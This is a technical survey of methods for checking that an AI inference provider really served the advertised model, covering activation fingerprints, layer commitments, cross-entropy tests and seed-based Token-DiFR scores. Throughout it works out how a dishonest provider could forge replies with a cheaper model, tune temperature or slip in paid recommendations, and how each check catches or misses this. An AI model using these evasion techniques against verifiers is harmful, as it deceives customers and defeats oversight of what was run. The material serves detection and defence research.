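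Requiring more values, more decimal places or a fingerprint at every token would not stop the forger, because its forced pass produces the correct values for all of these. For applications that need the most confidence, Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining Activation-DiFR with their separate check on the sampling seed. Prime Intellect likewise added a check on token probabilities when it used TOPLOC in INTELLECT-2.

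### Checking every layer

TOPLOC checks only the final layer, so a provider might tamper with earlier layers without much changing the values it checks. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) designed such attacks in *TensorCommitments*, altering the model's weights or the prompt while keeping the final-layer fingerprint nearly intact. TOPLOC missed many of them. The researchers' method improved detection by 12% when the attack added noise to the model and by 48% when it tampered with the prompt.

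They also tested three shortcuts that a provider might take to save money. The table shows how often each method detected them.

| Shortcut | TOPLOC | TensorCommitments |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified weight matrices | 73% | 92% |
| Skipped layers | 97% | 99% |
| 4-bit arithmetic reported as 16-bit | 62% | 90% |

In their method, the provider computes a cryptographic commitment to the internal values of every layer, a short tag that prevents the provider from changing those values later without detection. The verifier then chooses some layers and asks for a few of their values, along with the inputs that produced them. The verifier recomputes those values with the model's weights and compares the results, allowing for rounding. For a reply that took LLaMA2-13B about 10 seconds, this added 98.6 milliseconds of work for the provider and 12 for the verifier, who did not need a graphics processor.

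Because the verifier checks only a sample, it may miss a fault. Baser and colleagues prove that, for a faulty layer,

P(accept) ≤ 1 − p[1 − (1 − ρ)^k]

apart from a negligible chance of breaking the cryptography. Here p is the probability that the verifier selects the layer, ρ is the share of its entries that are wrong by more than the tolerance, and k is the number of entries checked. If the verifier selects the layer half the time, 10% of the entries are wrong and it checks 20 of them, the provider escapes at most 56% of the time.

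For forced text, the provider has run the advertised model correctly in every layer, so no entries are wrong. This makes ρ 0 and the limit on the chance of acceptance 1, however many layers or entries are checked. Baser and colleagues note that a commitment does not establish where the values came from, and that finding errors depends on the audits. But the audits recompute internal values from other internal values, and do not cover how the provider selected the tokens.

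### What a forced pass costs

Karvonen and colleagues argue that fingerprints might still deter cheating if passing them cost as much as honest service. But the forger can run the advertised model at prefill speed, which still saves some of the money.

Suppose decoding with the large model costs $10 per million tokens, and prefill costs $2.50 because it is four times as fast. Suppose also that a small model costs a tenth as much in both phases. The provider receives 1,000 requests, each with a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token reply, for a total of a million prompt tokens and a million reply tokens.

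An honest provider pays $2.50 to process the prompts and $10 to generate the replies, a total of $12.50. A forger pays $1.25 to do both with the small model, then $5 to run the prompts and replies, two million tokens in all, through the large model in prefill. The forger's total is $6.25. Without the fingerprint check it would pay only $1.25, so the check cuts its saving from 90% to 50%.

The saving depends on how much faster prefill is. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* gives a range of three to ten times, compared with the three to five mentioned earlier.

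| Prefill speed relative to decode | Honest cost | Forged cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $13.33 | $8.00 | 40% |
| 4 times | $12.50 | $6.25 | 50% |
| 5 times | $12.00 | $5.20 | 57% |
| 10 times | $11.00 | $3.10 | 72% |

The same difference in speed makes checking practical for the verifier. Wang and colleagues also built VeriLLM's verification around the fact that decode takes up most of inference time. Any improvement that speeds up prefill helps both verifiers and forgers.

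More generally, if decoding one token with the large model costs 1, the forger saves

L(1 − 1/r − s) − sP/r

on each reply. L is the length of the reply and P the length of the prompt, both in tokens, r is the speed of prefill relative to decode, and s is the cost of the substitute model relative to the large one. The formula also shows when the economic defence works.

One such case is a substitute that is not much cheaper to run than the original. If the prompt and reply are equally long and prefill is four times as fast as generation, the saving disappears when the substitute costs 60% as much as the original. A quantized copy, the example Karvonen and colleagues give, may well cost that much. Their argument may therefore hold against a provider who only compresses the advertised model.

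The forger also saves little when prompts are long and replies are short, because an honest provider already does most of its work in prefill. With 10,000-token prompts and 500-token replies, 1,000 requests would cost the honest provider $30 and the forger $29.25. With 200-token prompts and 5,000-token replies, they would cost $50.50 and $18.05, a saving of 64%.

These figures leave out some of the forger's costs, such as the memory needed to hold both models, although the forger needs fewer machines for the large model because each machine processes more tokens. The figures also compare the forger with an honest provider who decodes one token at a time. Many honest providers could get part of the same saving from ordinary speculative decoding, so the forger's advantage over an efficient competitor would be smaller.

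The verifier could demand each fingerprint as soon as the provider sends the 32 tokens it covers. The forger would then have to alternate between the models, writing 32 tokens with the small one and then running them through the large one. This would be less efficient than a single long pass, but the forger would still load the large model's weights from memory once per 32 tokens instead of once per token.

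If many customers send exactly the same prompt, the provider can save even more computation by storing one reply with its TOPLOC fingerprint and returning both each time, without running either model. The fingerprint remains valid because the weights, prompt and reply have not changed. With Activation-DiFR, the verifier could change the projection seed for each request. The provider would then have to run the large model again or store the full hidden states, which take about 8 kilobytes per token if each state has 4,096 16-bit values.

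None of this deters a provider who wants to influence what the customer reads. In the vitamin example, the large model writes the reply, then processes it again without the hidden instruction. At the hypothetical prices above, the second pass costs half a cent per reply, which an advertiser might pay for a recommendation that appears to come from the model.

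## 2025: checking how likely the tokens were under the named model

Running a reply through the reference model gives a verifier the internal values that a fingerprint such as the one from Ong and colleagues summarises, and also the probability of every token in the reply. A small model's text will contain some tokens that the large model would hardly ever pick, and the verifier can spot these even if the provider has forced the text through the large model. The check takes almost no extra computation and catches crude forgeries, but a forger with the model's weights can compute the same probabilities and choose text that scores normally.

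### Peaks near 1 and 0

In May 2025, the INTELLECT-2 training run used a check of this kind to catch participants who ran the large model only for prefill. The run rewarded strangers for solutions to mathematics and coding problems, and participants whose files were rejected were penalized and expelled from the pool.

According to Jaghouar and colleagues, the validators examined the distribution of the large model's probabilities for the received tokens. With honest sampling, most of these probabilities are near 1, and they become less common towards 0. Forged text produces a second peak near 0.

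The peak near 1 exists because much of any text is almost certain given what precedes it, such as the end of a long word or a number copied from the line above. According to figures from Karvonen and colleagues, nine in ten tokens in honest text from Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1 had a probability above about 0.17, and one in a hundred had a probability below 0.015. For Qwen3-30B, the corresponding figures were 0.38 and 0.06.

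The second peak comes from places where the large model is confident and the small one is less so. Suppose the large model gives one token a probability of 0.98 and another 0.02, while the small model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Honest text will contain the unlikely token in 2% of such places, and forged text in 20%.

Only some tokens in a forged text look unlikely under the large model, so the verifier's evidence comes mostly from the points where the two models' predictions differ. If the large model gave "Paris" a high probability and the small one produced "Lyon", that token scores close to 0. But the large model then has "Lyon" in its context, and may give the following sentences about Lyon a fairly high probability.

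Jaghouar and colleagues did not publish a threshold for the second peak, or say how often the check caught forged text or rejected honest text. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025), on a later run with the same kind of volunteer network, gives a false positive rate of 0.000925%, or 37 penalties in four million samples. That rate is for the whole verification system, which by then also included a check that reproduces the random draws. It does not measure how many forgeries got through.

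### When a reply may end

INTELLECT-2 had a separate rule against cutting replies short. The prompts in the main run specified between 2,000 and 10,000 tokens of reasoning, so a participant could have saved a lot of computation by stopping early. The validators accepted a reply only if it reached the maximum length or finished with an end token whose probability under the large model was above 0.1.

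This rule stops a participant from adding an end token in the middle of a sentence, but it also rejects some honest replies. Suppose the model gives the end token a probability of 0.001 at each of 100 sentence endings. An honest reply has almost a 10% chance of stopping at one of them, and the validators would then reject it.

The rule also leaves a forger some freedom over where to end a reply. If the end token has a probability of 0.12 at some point, an honest reply would continue 88% of the time, but a participant who always stopped there would still pass.

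Jaghouar and colleagues also prevented participants from choosing their own problems. A formula determined each machine's problems from its address, the training step and the number of earlier submissions. Otherwise a participant could have picked problems it had already solved, or ones a small model could solve easily.

### VeriLLM's comparison of tokens

In September 2025, Wang and colleagues described the same attack in their VeriLLM paper, calling it "forged output via small model". In their main defence, the verifier recomputes the last layer's states, works out which tokens the model would have produced from them, and compares these with the tokens it received. Wang and colleagues claim that unless the forged text is identical to the model's true output, the comparison will find mismatches at several positions "with overwhelming probability".

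This argument assumes that the model has one true output for each prompt. That is true under greedy decoding, and the formulas in VeriLLM do select the most probable token at each step. The check can then be very strong. Suppose a small model agrees with the large model's top choice at 80% of positions, independently. Its text would pass a check of 10 positions 11% of the time, and a check of 50 positions about once in 70,000 attempts.

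The number of positions checked therefore matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues refer to several positions in their analysis of the attack, but their protocol's formula compares tokens only at the last one. The small model in this example would pass this check 80% of the time, and a forger could pass every time by letting the large model choose the last token.

Above temperature 0, the comparison does not work. If the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at each position, honest text contains the top choice only 70% of the time. A verifier who required the top choice at all 20 positions checked would accept fewer than one honest reply in 1,000. Comparing against newly sampled tokens would not help, because a new sample would match an honest token only 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²).

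The provider and the verifier can avoid this problem by using the same sampling seed. Wang and colleagues mention this reseeded decoding when they discuss replies that end too early. Their claim of overwhelming detection holds for forged text only if decoding is greedy or reseeded.

VeriLLM has another defence against forged text. It splits the model's layers across several machines, and a scheduler passes the internal states from one machine to the next. When the last machine returns a token, the scheduler appends it to the text and sends the text back to the first machine. Digital signatures bind the tokens and states into one ordered record.

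This makes it hard to submit a finished text in a single prefill pass, so the forger loses much of the saving. But the last machine still converts the final state into a token, and its owner could return any token instead. The other machines would then correctly compute the states that follow from it. The record would be complete and consistent, so only the token comparison could detect the substitution.

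Wang and colleagues tested the protocol on a prototype by introducing four kinds of cheating. They report that it detected forged output more than 99.8% of the time and penalized cheating after 2.4 seconds on average. They do not name the small model or give the sampling temperature or false alarm rate for this test, so the 99.8% figure is poor evidence about ordinary replies sampled at temperature 1. A separate study of VeriLLM's thresholds found 99.85% detection with 1.9% false alarms, but it covered quantized models and verifiers who skipped their work.

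### The average surprise of a text

A verifier without a seed can still check whether the tokens are, on average, about as surprising as honestly sampled ones. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. The surprisals of A, B and C are 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30 nats. The average surprisal of a reply's tokens is the reply's cross-entropy under the reference model.

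Suppose the reference model has distribution p, but the tokens come from another source with distribution q. The expected surprisal is

−Σ_i q_i ln p_i = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

The entropy H(q) = −Σ_i q_i ln q_i measures how unpredictable the source is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p) = Σ_i q_i ln(q_i / p_i) measures how far the source is from the reference model. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. For honest text, q equals p, so the expected surprisal is H(p).

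With p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), honest text averages

0.7 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.80 nats.

If the provider uses a small model with q = (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), the average is

0.5 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.3 × 2.30 = 1.19 nats.

Of this, 1.03 is the small model's own entropy and 0.16 is the divergence.

The verifier can detect a gap this large from little text. For 100 honest tokens, the average lies between 0.66 and 0.94 about 95% of the time. For 100 tokens from the small model, the range is 1.02 to 1.36. With about 44 tokens, a threshold between the honest and small-model averages would misclassify 5% of honest samples and 5% of small-model samples.

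Real text is harder to judge because its entropy varies with its content. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a list of consecutive numbers, which has a much lower cross-entropy than a list of random numbers, even if the model sampled both honestly. A verifier can allow for this by subtracting the entropy at each position:

D = (1/n) Σ_t [−ln p_t(x_t) − H(p_t)]

Here x_t is the token at position t, p_t is the reference model's distribution at that position, and n is the number of tokens. D averages 0 for text that was actually sampled from the model, whatever its subject. The verifier can compute H(p_t) from the logits it already has, but it must apply the temperature and top-p that the provider promised. Otherwise it would compare the text with the wrong distribution.

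### Text that is too predictable

Forged text can also have a lower average surprisal than honestly sampled text. If the provider returned 100 As in a row, the average would be 0.36. A verifier who flagged only high averages would accept this reply, although honest sampling would produce it only about three times in 10^16.

In practice, boilerplate, a well-known passage that the model has memorised, or text sampled at a low temperature could have this effect. The divergence in the formula is never negative, but a source with low entropy can still bring the total below H(p). The test therefore needs a lower limit as well as an upper one.

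A forger can also aim for a typical likelihood by lowering the small model's temperature. This makes its text more predictable, which offsets the divergence from the reference model. In the example, the two effects cancel at a temperature of about 0.37.

| Source of the text | A | B | C | Entropy | Divergence | Average surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.802 | 0 | 0.802 |
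| Small model, temperature 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.030 | 0.161 | 1.191 |
| Small model, temperature 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.705 | 0.097 | 0.802 |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.357 | 0.357 |

Collecting more text would not help a verifier who looks only at the average, because the advertised model and the cooled small model have the same average. But the small model produces too few Bs and too many Cs. In 100 tokens, the verifier would expect 70 As, 20 Bs and 10 Cs, and might find 75, 6 and 19. By a chi-squared test, which compares observed counts with expected ones, an honest provider would have only about a 1 in 9,000 chance of producing counts this far off.

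In real text, the distribution changes at every position, so the verifier cannot simply count words. It could collect the positions where the reference model gives its top choice a probability of about 0.7, and check that the top choice appears at about 70% of them. It could do the same for second choices and other probabilities.

A verifier who suspects a particular small model can do better by dividing the text's probability under that model by its probability under the large one. On average, each forged token raises the logarithm of this ratio by the divergence. For the cooled small model, the ratio would reach 1,000 after about 71 tokens, while honest text has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000. But the verifier has to specify the substitute and its temperature in advance.

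### Tuning the temperature of a real model

Karvonen and colleagues tuned the temperature in this way on Llama 3.1 8B. They substituted compressed versions of the same model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.89 for one with 4-bit weights and to 0.96 for one with an 8-bit key-value cache. Detectors based on cross-entropy then did little better than chance, but the team's own score, based on the sampling seed, still detected both substitutes. The experiment does not show how well temperature tuning would disguise a different, smaller model.

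The experiment did not include a forced pass, but this makes no difference to a test that uses only the text.

The table shows the average surprisal for Llama and for Qwen3-8B, which the researchers treated in the same way. It also shows how many tokens the reference model's sampling filters would have excluded. These filters were top-p and top-k, with top-k set to keep only the 50 most probable tokens.

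| Source of the text | Llama, average | Llama, excluded | Qwen, average | Qwen, excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, five setups | 0.50–0.51 | 0.04–0.05% | 0.37–0.38 | 0.05–0.06% |
| 4-bit weights | 0.56 | 0.92% | 0.40 | 0.85% |
| 4-bit weights, tuned | 0.46 | 0.39% | 0.37 | 0.51% |
| 8-bit cache | 0.53 | 0.29% | 0.38 | 0.28% |
| 8-bit cache, tuned | 0.48 | 0.16% | 0.37 | 0.18% |

On Llama, the tuning lowered the 4-bit version's average too far, to 0.46, below the honest range. Karvonen and colleagues did not count this as suspicious, because they applied the same one-sided rule as for fingerprints, treating any score lower than the honest one as equivalent to chance.

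The rule protects honest providers whose hardware matches the verifier's. It is less convincing for cross-entropy, because matching hardware does not make a text more predictable. The five honest setups used different processors and software, yet their average cross-entropies differed by only 0.01. A two-sided test could have distinguished the tuned 4-bit version from honest text using about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens, with 1% false positives and 1% false negatives. The near-chance result on Llama therefore depends partly on the one-sided scoring.

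The attack itself is still sound. On Qwen, both tuned versions averaged 0.37, which is within the honest range, so even a two-sided test of the average would have been unlikely to detect them.

The excluded tokens are a better clue. An honest provider returns one only when numerical noise moves a token across the filter's boundary, which happened about five times in 10,000 tokens. The tuned 4-bit version of Llama returned about 39 in 10,000. If a verifier flagged any set of 3,000 tokens that contained six or more excluded ones, it would wrongly flag an honest provider less than 1% of the time and miss the tuned version about 2% of the time. These estimates assume that the tokens are independent and that the forger does not know the rule. A forger who knew it could find the excluded tokens during the forced pass and replace them.

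### Where the check works well

The main advantage of cross-entropy is that the provider does not have to reveal or accept a seed. Karvonen and colleagues recommend it as a fallback when the two sides cannot synchronise their random draws. It needs about five to ten times as much text as their seed-based score to detect changes such as quantization, but it can still detect major sampling bugs and wrong temperatures.

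Cross-entropy sometimes does better than the seed-based score. On Qwen3-30B, with honest runs from a mix of hardware, the researchers tried to detect an increase in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. After 10,000 tokens, the average seed-based score had an AUC of only 0.77, and it was no better than chance when they allowed at most 1% false alarms. Cross-entropy detected the change reliably. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, which directly raises the average surprisal, here from 0.27 to 0.29. In the three-token example, the same change raises it from 0.80 to 0.85.

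Cross-entropy also did better on the same model when a simulated bug made the engine pick 1% of tokens at random from the 32 most probable, ignoring their logits. A correctly run model often gives one token nearly all the probability, so most of the other 31 candidates are very improbable.

The check is strongest when the customer asks for replies at temperature 0, because every token should then be the model's top choice, except where two candidates are almost tied. In the three-token example, a single B would expose a forger, and tuning a small model's temperature would not help the forger.

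In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues audited five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens of greedy replies from each. Groq's scores were close to those of the uncompressed model, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. The researchers do not accuse any of the five of cheating.

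A dishonest provider can recognise requests for temperature 0, answer those honestly and cheat on the rest. Karvonen and colleagues also note that it could search through many candidate texts for one with a low cross-entropy. They consider this unattractive because of the extra computation and delay. Those would deter a provider who wants to save money, but one who wants to place a particular message might accept them.

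### Forged text that scores normally

A forger can hide an unlikely passage by making the rest of the reply more predictable. Suppose 50 tokens of a 300-token reply are an advertisement with an average surprisal of 2.0. If the other 250 average 0.56, the whole reply averages 0.80, the same as honest text in the three-token example. The verifier can catch this by also testing shorter stretches. The average over 50 honest tokens has a standard deviation of about 0.10, so an average of 2.0 would be about 12 standard deviations above the expected 0.80.

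The forger then has to make each stretch look normal, for example by correcting the small model's tokens with the large model's probabilities. In the example, the small model produces C 30% of the time instead of 10%. If the forger replaces two-thirds of the Cs with As, the frequencies become 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which exactly match the advertised model's.

Speculative decoding uses this rule. The large model accepts a drafted token with probability min(1, p/q), where p and q are now the probabilities that the large and small models give to that token. If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens that the small model produces too rarely. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this often generates text at two to three times the usual speed. A provider who corrected its forgeries this thoroughly would end up serving real samples from the advertised model. So a stricter likelihood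 check pushes a provider who only wants to save money towards honest service.

A provider who wants to steer the customer can pass the check without any correction, as long as the model might well have written the chosen text. Suppose a traveller asks for a hotel, and the model would name each of four hotels with probability 0.25. The provider takes a commission from one of them and always names it. The surprisal of each name and the entropy at that position are both 1.39 nats, so D for that token is exactly 0 whichever hotel is named, and no threshold can separate the paid recommendation from an honest one.

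The traveller has only one reply, so they can't see the pattern. Many replies would reveal it, because an honest provider would name that hotel ten times in a row only about once in a million attempts.

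## November 2025: checking the tokens against the random seed

A verifier who knows the sampling seed can get some evidence from the traveller's single reply about whether the hotel was forced. The seed determines which of the four hotels an honest run would name, and it selects the one that pays a commission only a quarter of the time. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues published Token-DiFR (token divergence from reference), which replays the random draw at every position and measures how far each received token is from the one the seed selects. Long stretches of forced text fail this check even if their internal values are genuine and their likelihood is normal, but a single changed word often passes.

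### Gumbel-max sampling

Most modern inference engines, including vLLM, do not pick a point on a line. They give every token in the vocabulary a random bonus and return the token with the highest total:

token = argmax_i (ℓ_i + T g_i)

Here ℓ_i is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and g_i is Gumbel noise, computed as −ln(−ln u), with u drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Nine in ten values of g_i lie between about −1.1 and 3.0.

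Suppose the seed in the three-token example produces noise of −0.3 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.2 for C. At temperature 1, log probabilities can replace the logits because the two differ by the same constant for every token.

| Token | Log probability | Gumbel noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.36 | −0.3 | −0.66 |
| B | −1.61 | 1.4 | −0.21 |
| C | −2.30 | 0.2 | −2.10 |

B has the highest total, so the engine returns B, although A is 3.5 times as probable.

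This procedure returns each token with exactly its softmax probability. The number −ln u behaves like a random waiting time that averages one minute. Dividing it by a token's probability gives the waiting time for an alarm that rings, on average, 0.7 times per minute for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C. The token with the highest total is the one whose alarm rings first, which is A 70% of the time. vLLM's code draws these waiting times directly.

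The noise depends only on the seed and the position in the reply, so a verifier with the seed and the same sampling code can regenerate it without further data from the provider.

### The Token-DiFR score

The verifier runs the prompt and the received reply through the reference model in one prefill pass, adds the regenerated noise to the logits at each position, and finds the winning token. The score is the gap between the winner's total and the claimed token's total:

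δ = max_i(ℓ_i + T g_i) − (ℓ_x + T g_x)

where x is the token the provider returned. In the example, a claimed B scores 0, a claimed A scores −0.21 + 0.66 = 0.45, and a claimed C scores 1.89.

The size of the gap helps distinguish forgery from numerical noise. If the Gumbel noise for A had been 0.14, A and B would have been almost tied, and a small rounding difference could have made an honest provider return A. The verifier would then see a mismatch, but its score would be only about 0.007. In the original example, an honest provider would return C only if its logits were off by almost 2.

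If top-p or top-k should have removed the claimed token, its score is infinite. The verifier therefore caps every score, so that one token cannot dominate, and averages the capped scores over many tokens. Karvonen and colleagues set the cap from the scores of honest runs, and found that a well-chosen cap could cut the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five. A cap at the 99.9th percentile generally worked well for detecting quantization, while detecting rare bugs required a higher one.

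They also tried counting the tokens that match. This needs no cap, but it treats a near tie the same as a large mismatch, and it was worse at separating honest runs from faulty ones.

### Engines that pick a point on a line

Some software, including Hugging Face's, uses inverse-probability sampling, which picks the token at a random point u on the line. Token-DiFR needs a different score for these engines, because there are no totals to subtract. Karvonen and colleagues propose

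score = ln[Φ((C_x − u)/σ) − Φ((C_(x−1) − u)/σ) + ε]

where C_(x−1) and C_x are the two ends of the claimed token's stretch of the line, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ is the amount of numerical noise the verifier expects, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents the logarithm of zero. The formula blurs the point u slightly and asks how much of the blur falls on the claimed token. High scores now mean agreement.

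Suppose u is 0.69 and σ is 0.01. A covers the line from 0 to 0.7 and B starts at 0.7, so 84% of the blur falls on A and 16% on B. A scores about −0.17 and B about −1.84, and the verifier would accept either token. Almost none of the blur reaches C, so C gets the lowest possible score.

Inverse-probability sampling is more sensitive to numerical noise than Gumbel-max sampling. A change in one token's probability moves the boundaries of the tokens after it on the line, and these shifts add up across a vocabulary of many thousands. Song (2026) measured this on artificial logits for 4,096 tokens in *FlashProve-Next*, a system for proving that a commercial model's reply is genuine. The table shows how often two slightly different sets of logits produced the same token from the same random draws.

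| Size of the difference in logits | Gumbel-max | Inverse-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 55% |
| 0.3 | 85% | 30% |
| 1.0 | 59% | 21% |

Song was interested in speculative decoding, where a draft model and a large model should agree as often as possible, but the same weakness affects a verifier. If the provider's logits differ from the verifier's, an honest reply produces more mismatches under inverse-probability sampling, so the verifier has to tolerate more of them.

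Karvonen and colleagues suggest simulation for samplers that have no convenient formula. The verifier adds random errors to the 100 highest logits, reruns the sampler with the same seed, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. A token that the sampler rarely produces in these runs is suspicious.

### Why well-chosen text fails

A forger can choose text that is just as probable as honest text and still fail, because the seed leaves very few acceptable continuations. Suppose someone draws each token from the correct distribution, 0.7 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C, but uses different random numbers. This token and the seed's token are both A with probability 0.49, both B with probability 0.04, and both C with probability 0.01, so they match 54% of the time, or at about 11 positions out of 20.

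Honest runs usually match at over 98% of positions. If the verifier accepted replies with at least 17 matches out of 20, it would reject about one honest reply in 1,700 and accept about one forged reply in 260.

The forger does a little better by always choosing A, which matches 70% of the time. About 11% of such replies would reach 17 matches. Over 100 tokens the advantage disappears, because always choosing A gives about 70 matches, far short of 98.

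The average score has a simple relation to the surprisal that likelihood checks use. Averaged over random Gumbel noise at temperature 1, the highest total is ln Σ_i exp(ℓ_i) + γ, where γ is a constant of about 0.58, and the total of a token picked without regard to the noise is ℓ_x + γ. The expected score of that token is therefore

E[δ] = ln Σ_i exp(ℓ_i) − ℓ_x = −ln p(x)

which is exactly its surprisal. An honest reply in the three-token example has a cross-entropy of 0.80 and an average score near 0. A forged reply with the same cross-entropy has an average score near 0.80. Both look normal to a likelihood check, and only the seed separates them.

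The forger also can no longer hide an unlikely passage among predictable ones. In the earlier example, the rest of the reply masked a 50-token advertisement whose tokens had an average surprisal of 2.0. Scores under the seed are never negative, so the rest of the reply cannot offset the 100 points that the advertisement adds on average.

Predictable text gives the verifier less evidence. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.98 and another 0.02, a token drawn with different randomness matches the verifier's 96% of the time. Over 20 such positions, a forger would match about 19 times, hardly less than an honest provider. A reply that quotes a well-known passage or repeats the customer's figures may therefore pass with any seed. But to change the meaning of such a passage, a forger has to use tokens with a low probability under the model, and a token with a probability of 0.02 scores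 3.9 on average.

Short replies have the same problem. If the whole reply is "yes", and the model would say "yes" 60% of the time, a forced "yes" matches the seed 60% of the time.

### What Karvonen and colleagues tested

The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B. The researchers gave each model 2,000 prompts from a collection of chat conversations and generated up to 512 tokens per reply, at temperature 1 with top-p 0.95 and top-k 50. They reported about a million tokens for each of nine configurations, but their tables list between about 380,000 and 810,000.

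Five of the nine configurations were honest. One was the reference setup, on a single H200 processor. The other four honest configurations used the older A100 processor, split the model over four processors of either type, or replaced vLLM with Hugging Face's software. The four dishonest configurations each had one fault: 4-bit weights, an 8-bit key-value cache, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or the wrong seed. In separate runs, the researchers simulated the sampling bug described earlier, which picks 1% of tokens at random from either 2 or 32 candidates.

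The researchers did not test text taken from elsewhere and forced through the model, in either the main experiments or the appendices. The closest test is the wrong-seed run, which represents a forger who matches the model's output distribution perfectly but uses the wrong seed.

| Model | Cross-entropy, honest | Cross-entropy, wrong seed | Seed score, honest | Seed score, wrong seed | Matches, honest | Matches, wrong seed |
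|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50–0.51 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 99% | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.37–0.38 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 99% | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.00–0.06 | 0.27 | 95–100% | 85% |

For each model, the honest and wrong-seed text had the same cross-entropy to within 0.01. The average seed score rose from nearly zero for the honest text to the cross-entropy for the wrong-seed text, as the formula predicts. Real text matched more often than the 54% in the example because so many of its tokens are nearly certain.

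In the same run on Qwen3-30B, the team's own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, did no better than chance at recognising the wrong seed with false alarms limited to 1%.

These results should carry over to forced text, because a forced pass changes nothing that the seed check uses. The large model will usually assign lower probability to text from a small model or an employee than to its own samples, so that text will score higher than the wrong-seed text. Unusually predictable text will score lower. These predictions are based on how the score works, and a direct experiment with text from several sources would still be useful.

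### How many tokens the check needs

The next table gives results for Qwen3-30B, the hardest of the three models, when the honest runs came from a mix of processors. The figures are AUC values over the range where the verifier wrongly flags at most 1% of honest batches (chance is still 0.5).

| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
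| 10 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.50 |

The paper's headline result is that the check detects 4-bit weights with an ordinary AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. A verifier who can tolerate only a few false alarms needs somewhat more tokens.

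A wrong seed is much easier to detect than a compressed model, because a model with 4-bit weights that uses the right seed still produces the expected token 92% or 93% of the time.

On the two smaller models, the check detected every fault within a few thousand tokens, even with mixed hardware. It needed 100 to 500 tokens to detect a wrong seed or 4-bit weights, and typically 1,000 to 5,000 to detect an 8-bit cache.

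The researchers trained a separate classifier for each fault on examples of that fault. A verifier who does not know what kind of cheating to expect would have to run several detectors at once, as Karvonen and colleagues recommend, and accept the false alarms from each one.

### Failures on Qwen3-30B

With mixed hardware, the average score detected neither the higher temperature on Qwen3-30B nor the bug that picked between the two most probable tokens.

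A temperature of 1.1 multiplies the Gumbel noise by 1.1 but leaves the random numbers unchanged, so the same token usually wins. In the three-token example, B still wins. On Qwen3-30B, the run at temperature 1.1 matched the verifier's tokens 99% of the time. An honest run on a single A100 matched only 97% of the time, because the verifier used an H200. The researchers' one-sided rule cleared the faulty provider because it matched more often than an honest one on different hardware. With the two-candidate bug, 99% of tokens also matched.

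When the provider's hardware and software matched the verifier's, the check detected these faults too, with a few thousand tokens.

Different hardware is at most part of the explanation. The model's average honest score was 0.02 on one A100 but below 0.005 when four A100s shared the work. Hugging Face's software gave 0.06. The researchers left those runs out of their main results because they differed from the reference about as much as runs with an 8-bit cache did. With those runs included, the check could no longer reliably detect the 8-bit cache. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was the model's design, which sends each token through only some of its parts, or details of the software.

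If the verifier tolerates an average score of 0.02, a dishonest provider whose hardware exactly matches the verifier's can use all of that allowance to replace words. In a 300-token reply, it could replace about four words as uncertain as the hotel's name without exceeding the average score of the honest A100 run.

Focusing on the largest scores is a partial remedy. In an appendix, Karvonen and colleagues set all but the highest 0.01% of scores to zero before averaging, so that common small differences would not obscure rare large ones. The check then detected the two-candidate bug perfectly with 10,000 tokens. They do not report whether this method also detects the higher temperature.

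The bug experiments come closest to testing replies that a provider has altered only in places. They also resemble a real fault, cited by Karvonen and colleagues, that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Its service sometimes failed to select the most probable tokens and put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. Fingerprints of the internal states would not reveal such a fault.

### One reply or a whole batch

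Karvonen and colleagues recommend batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens for most purposes, or roughly 17 to 33 replies of 300 tokens each. They point out that a batch this size tests the provider's service as a whole and does not establish whether each reply is genuine.

A wholly forged reply should be recognisable from far less text than the large batches used to detect small faults such as a compressed cache. At the rates measured on Llama, an honest reply of 300 tokens would have two or three mismatches, while a reply with the right distribution but the wrong randomness would have about 72. On Qwen3-30B with an A100 provider, the numbers are about 8 and 45.

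The researchers did not measure error rates for individual replies. They built each batch by drawing tokens at random from all the replies of a configuration, so a batch of 100 tokens mixes many subjects. In a single reply, 100 tokens may all belong to a table or a piece of code in which almost every token is predictable. A verifier judging single replies would need thresholds that account for this.

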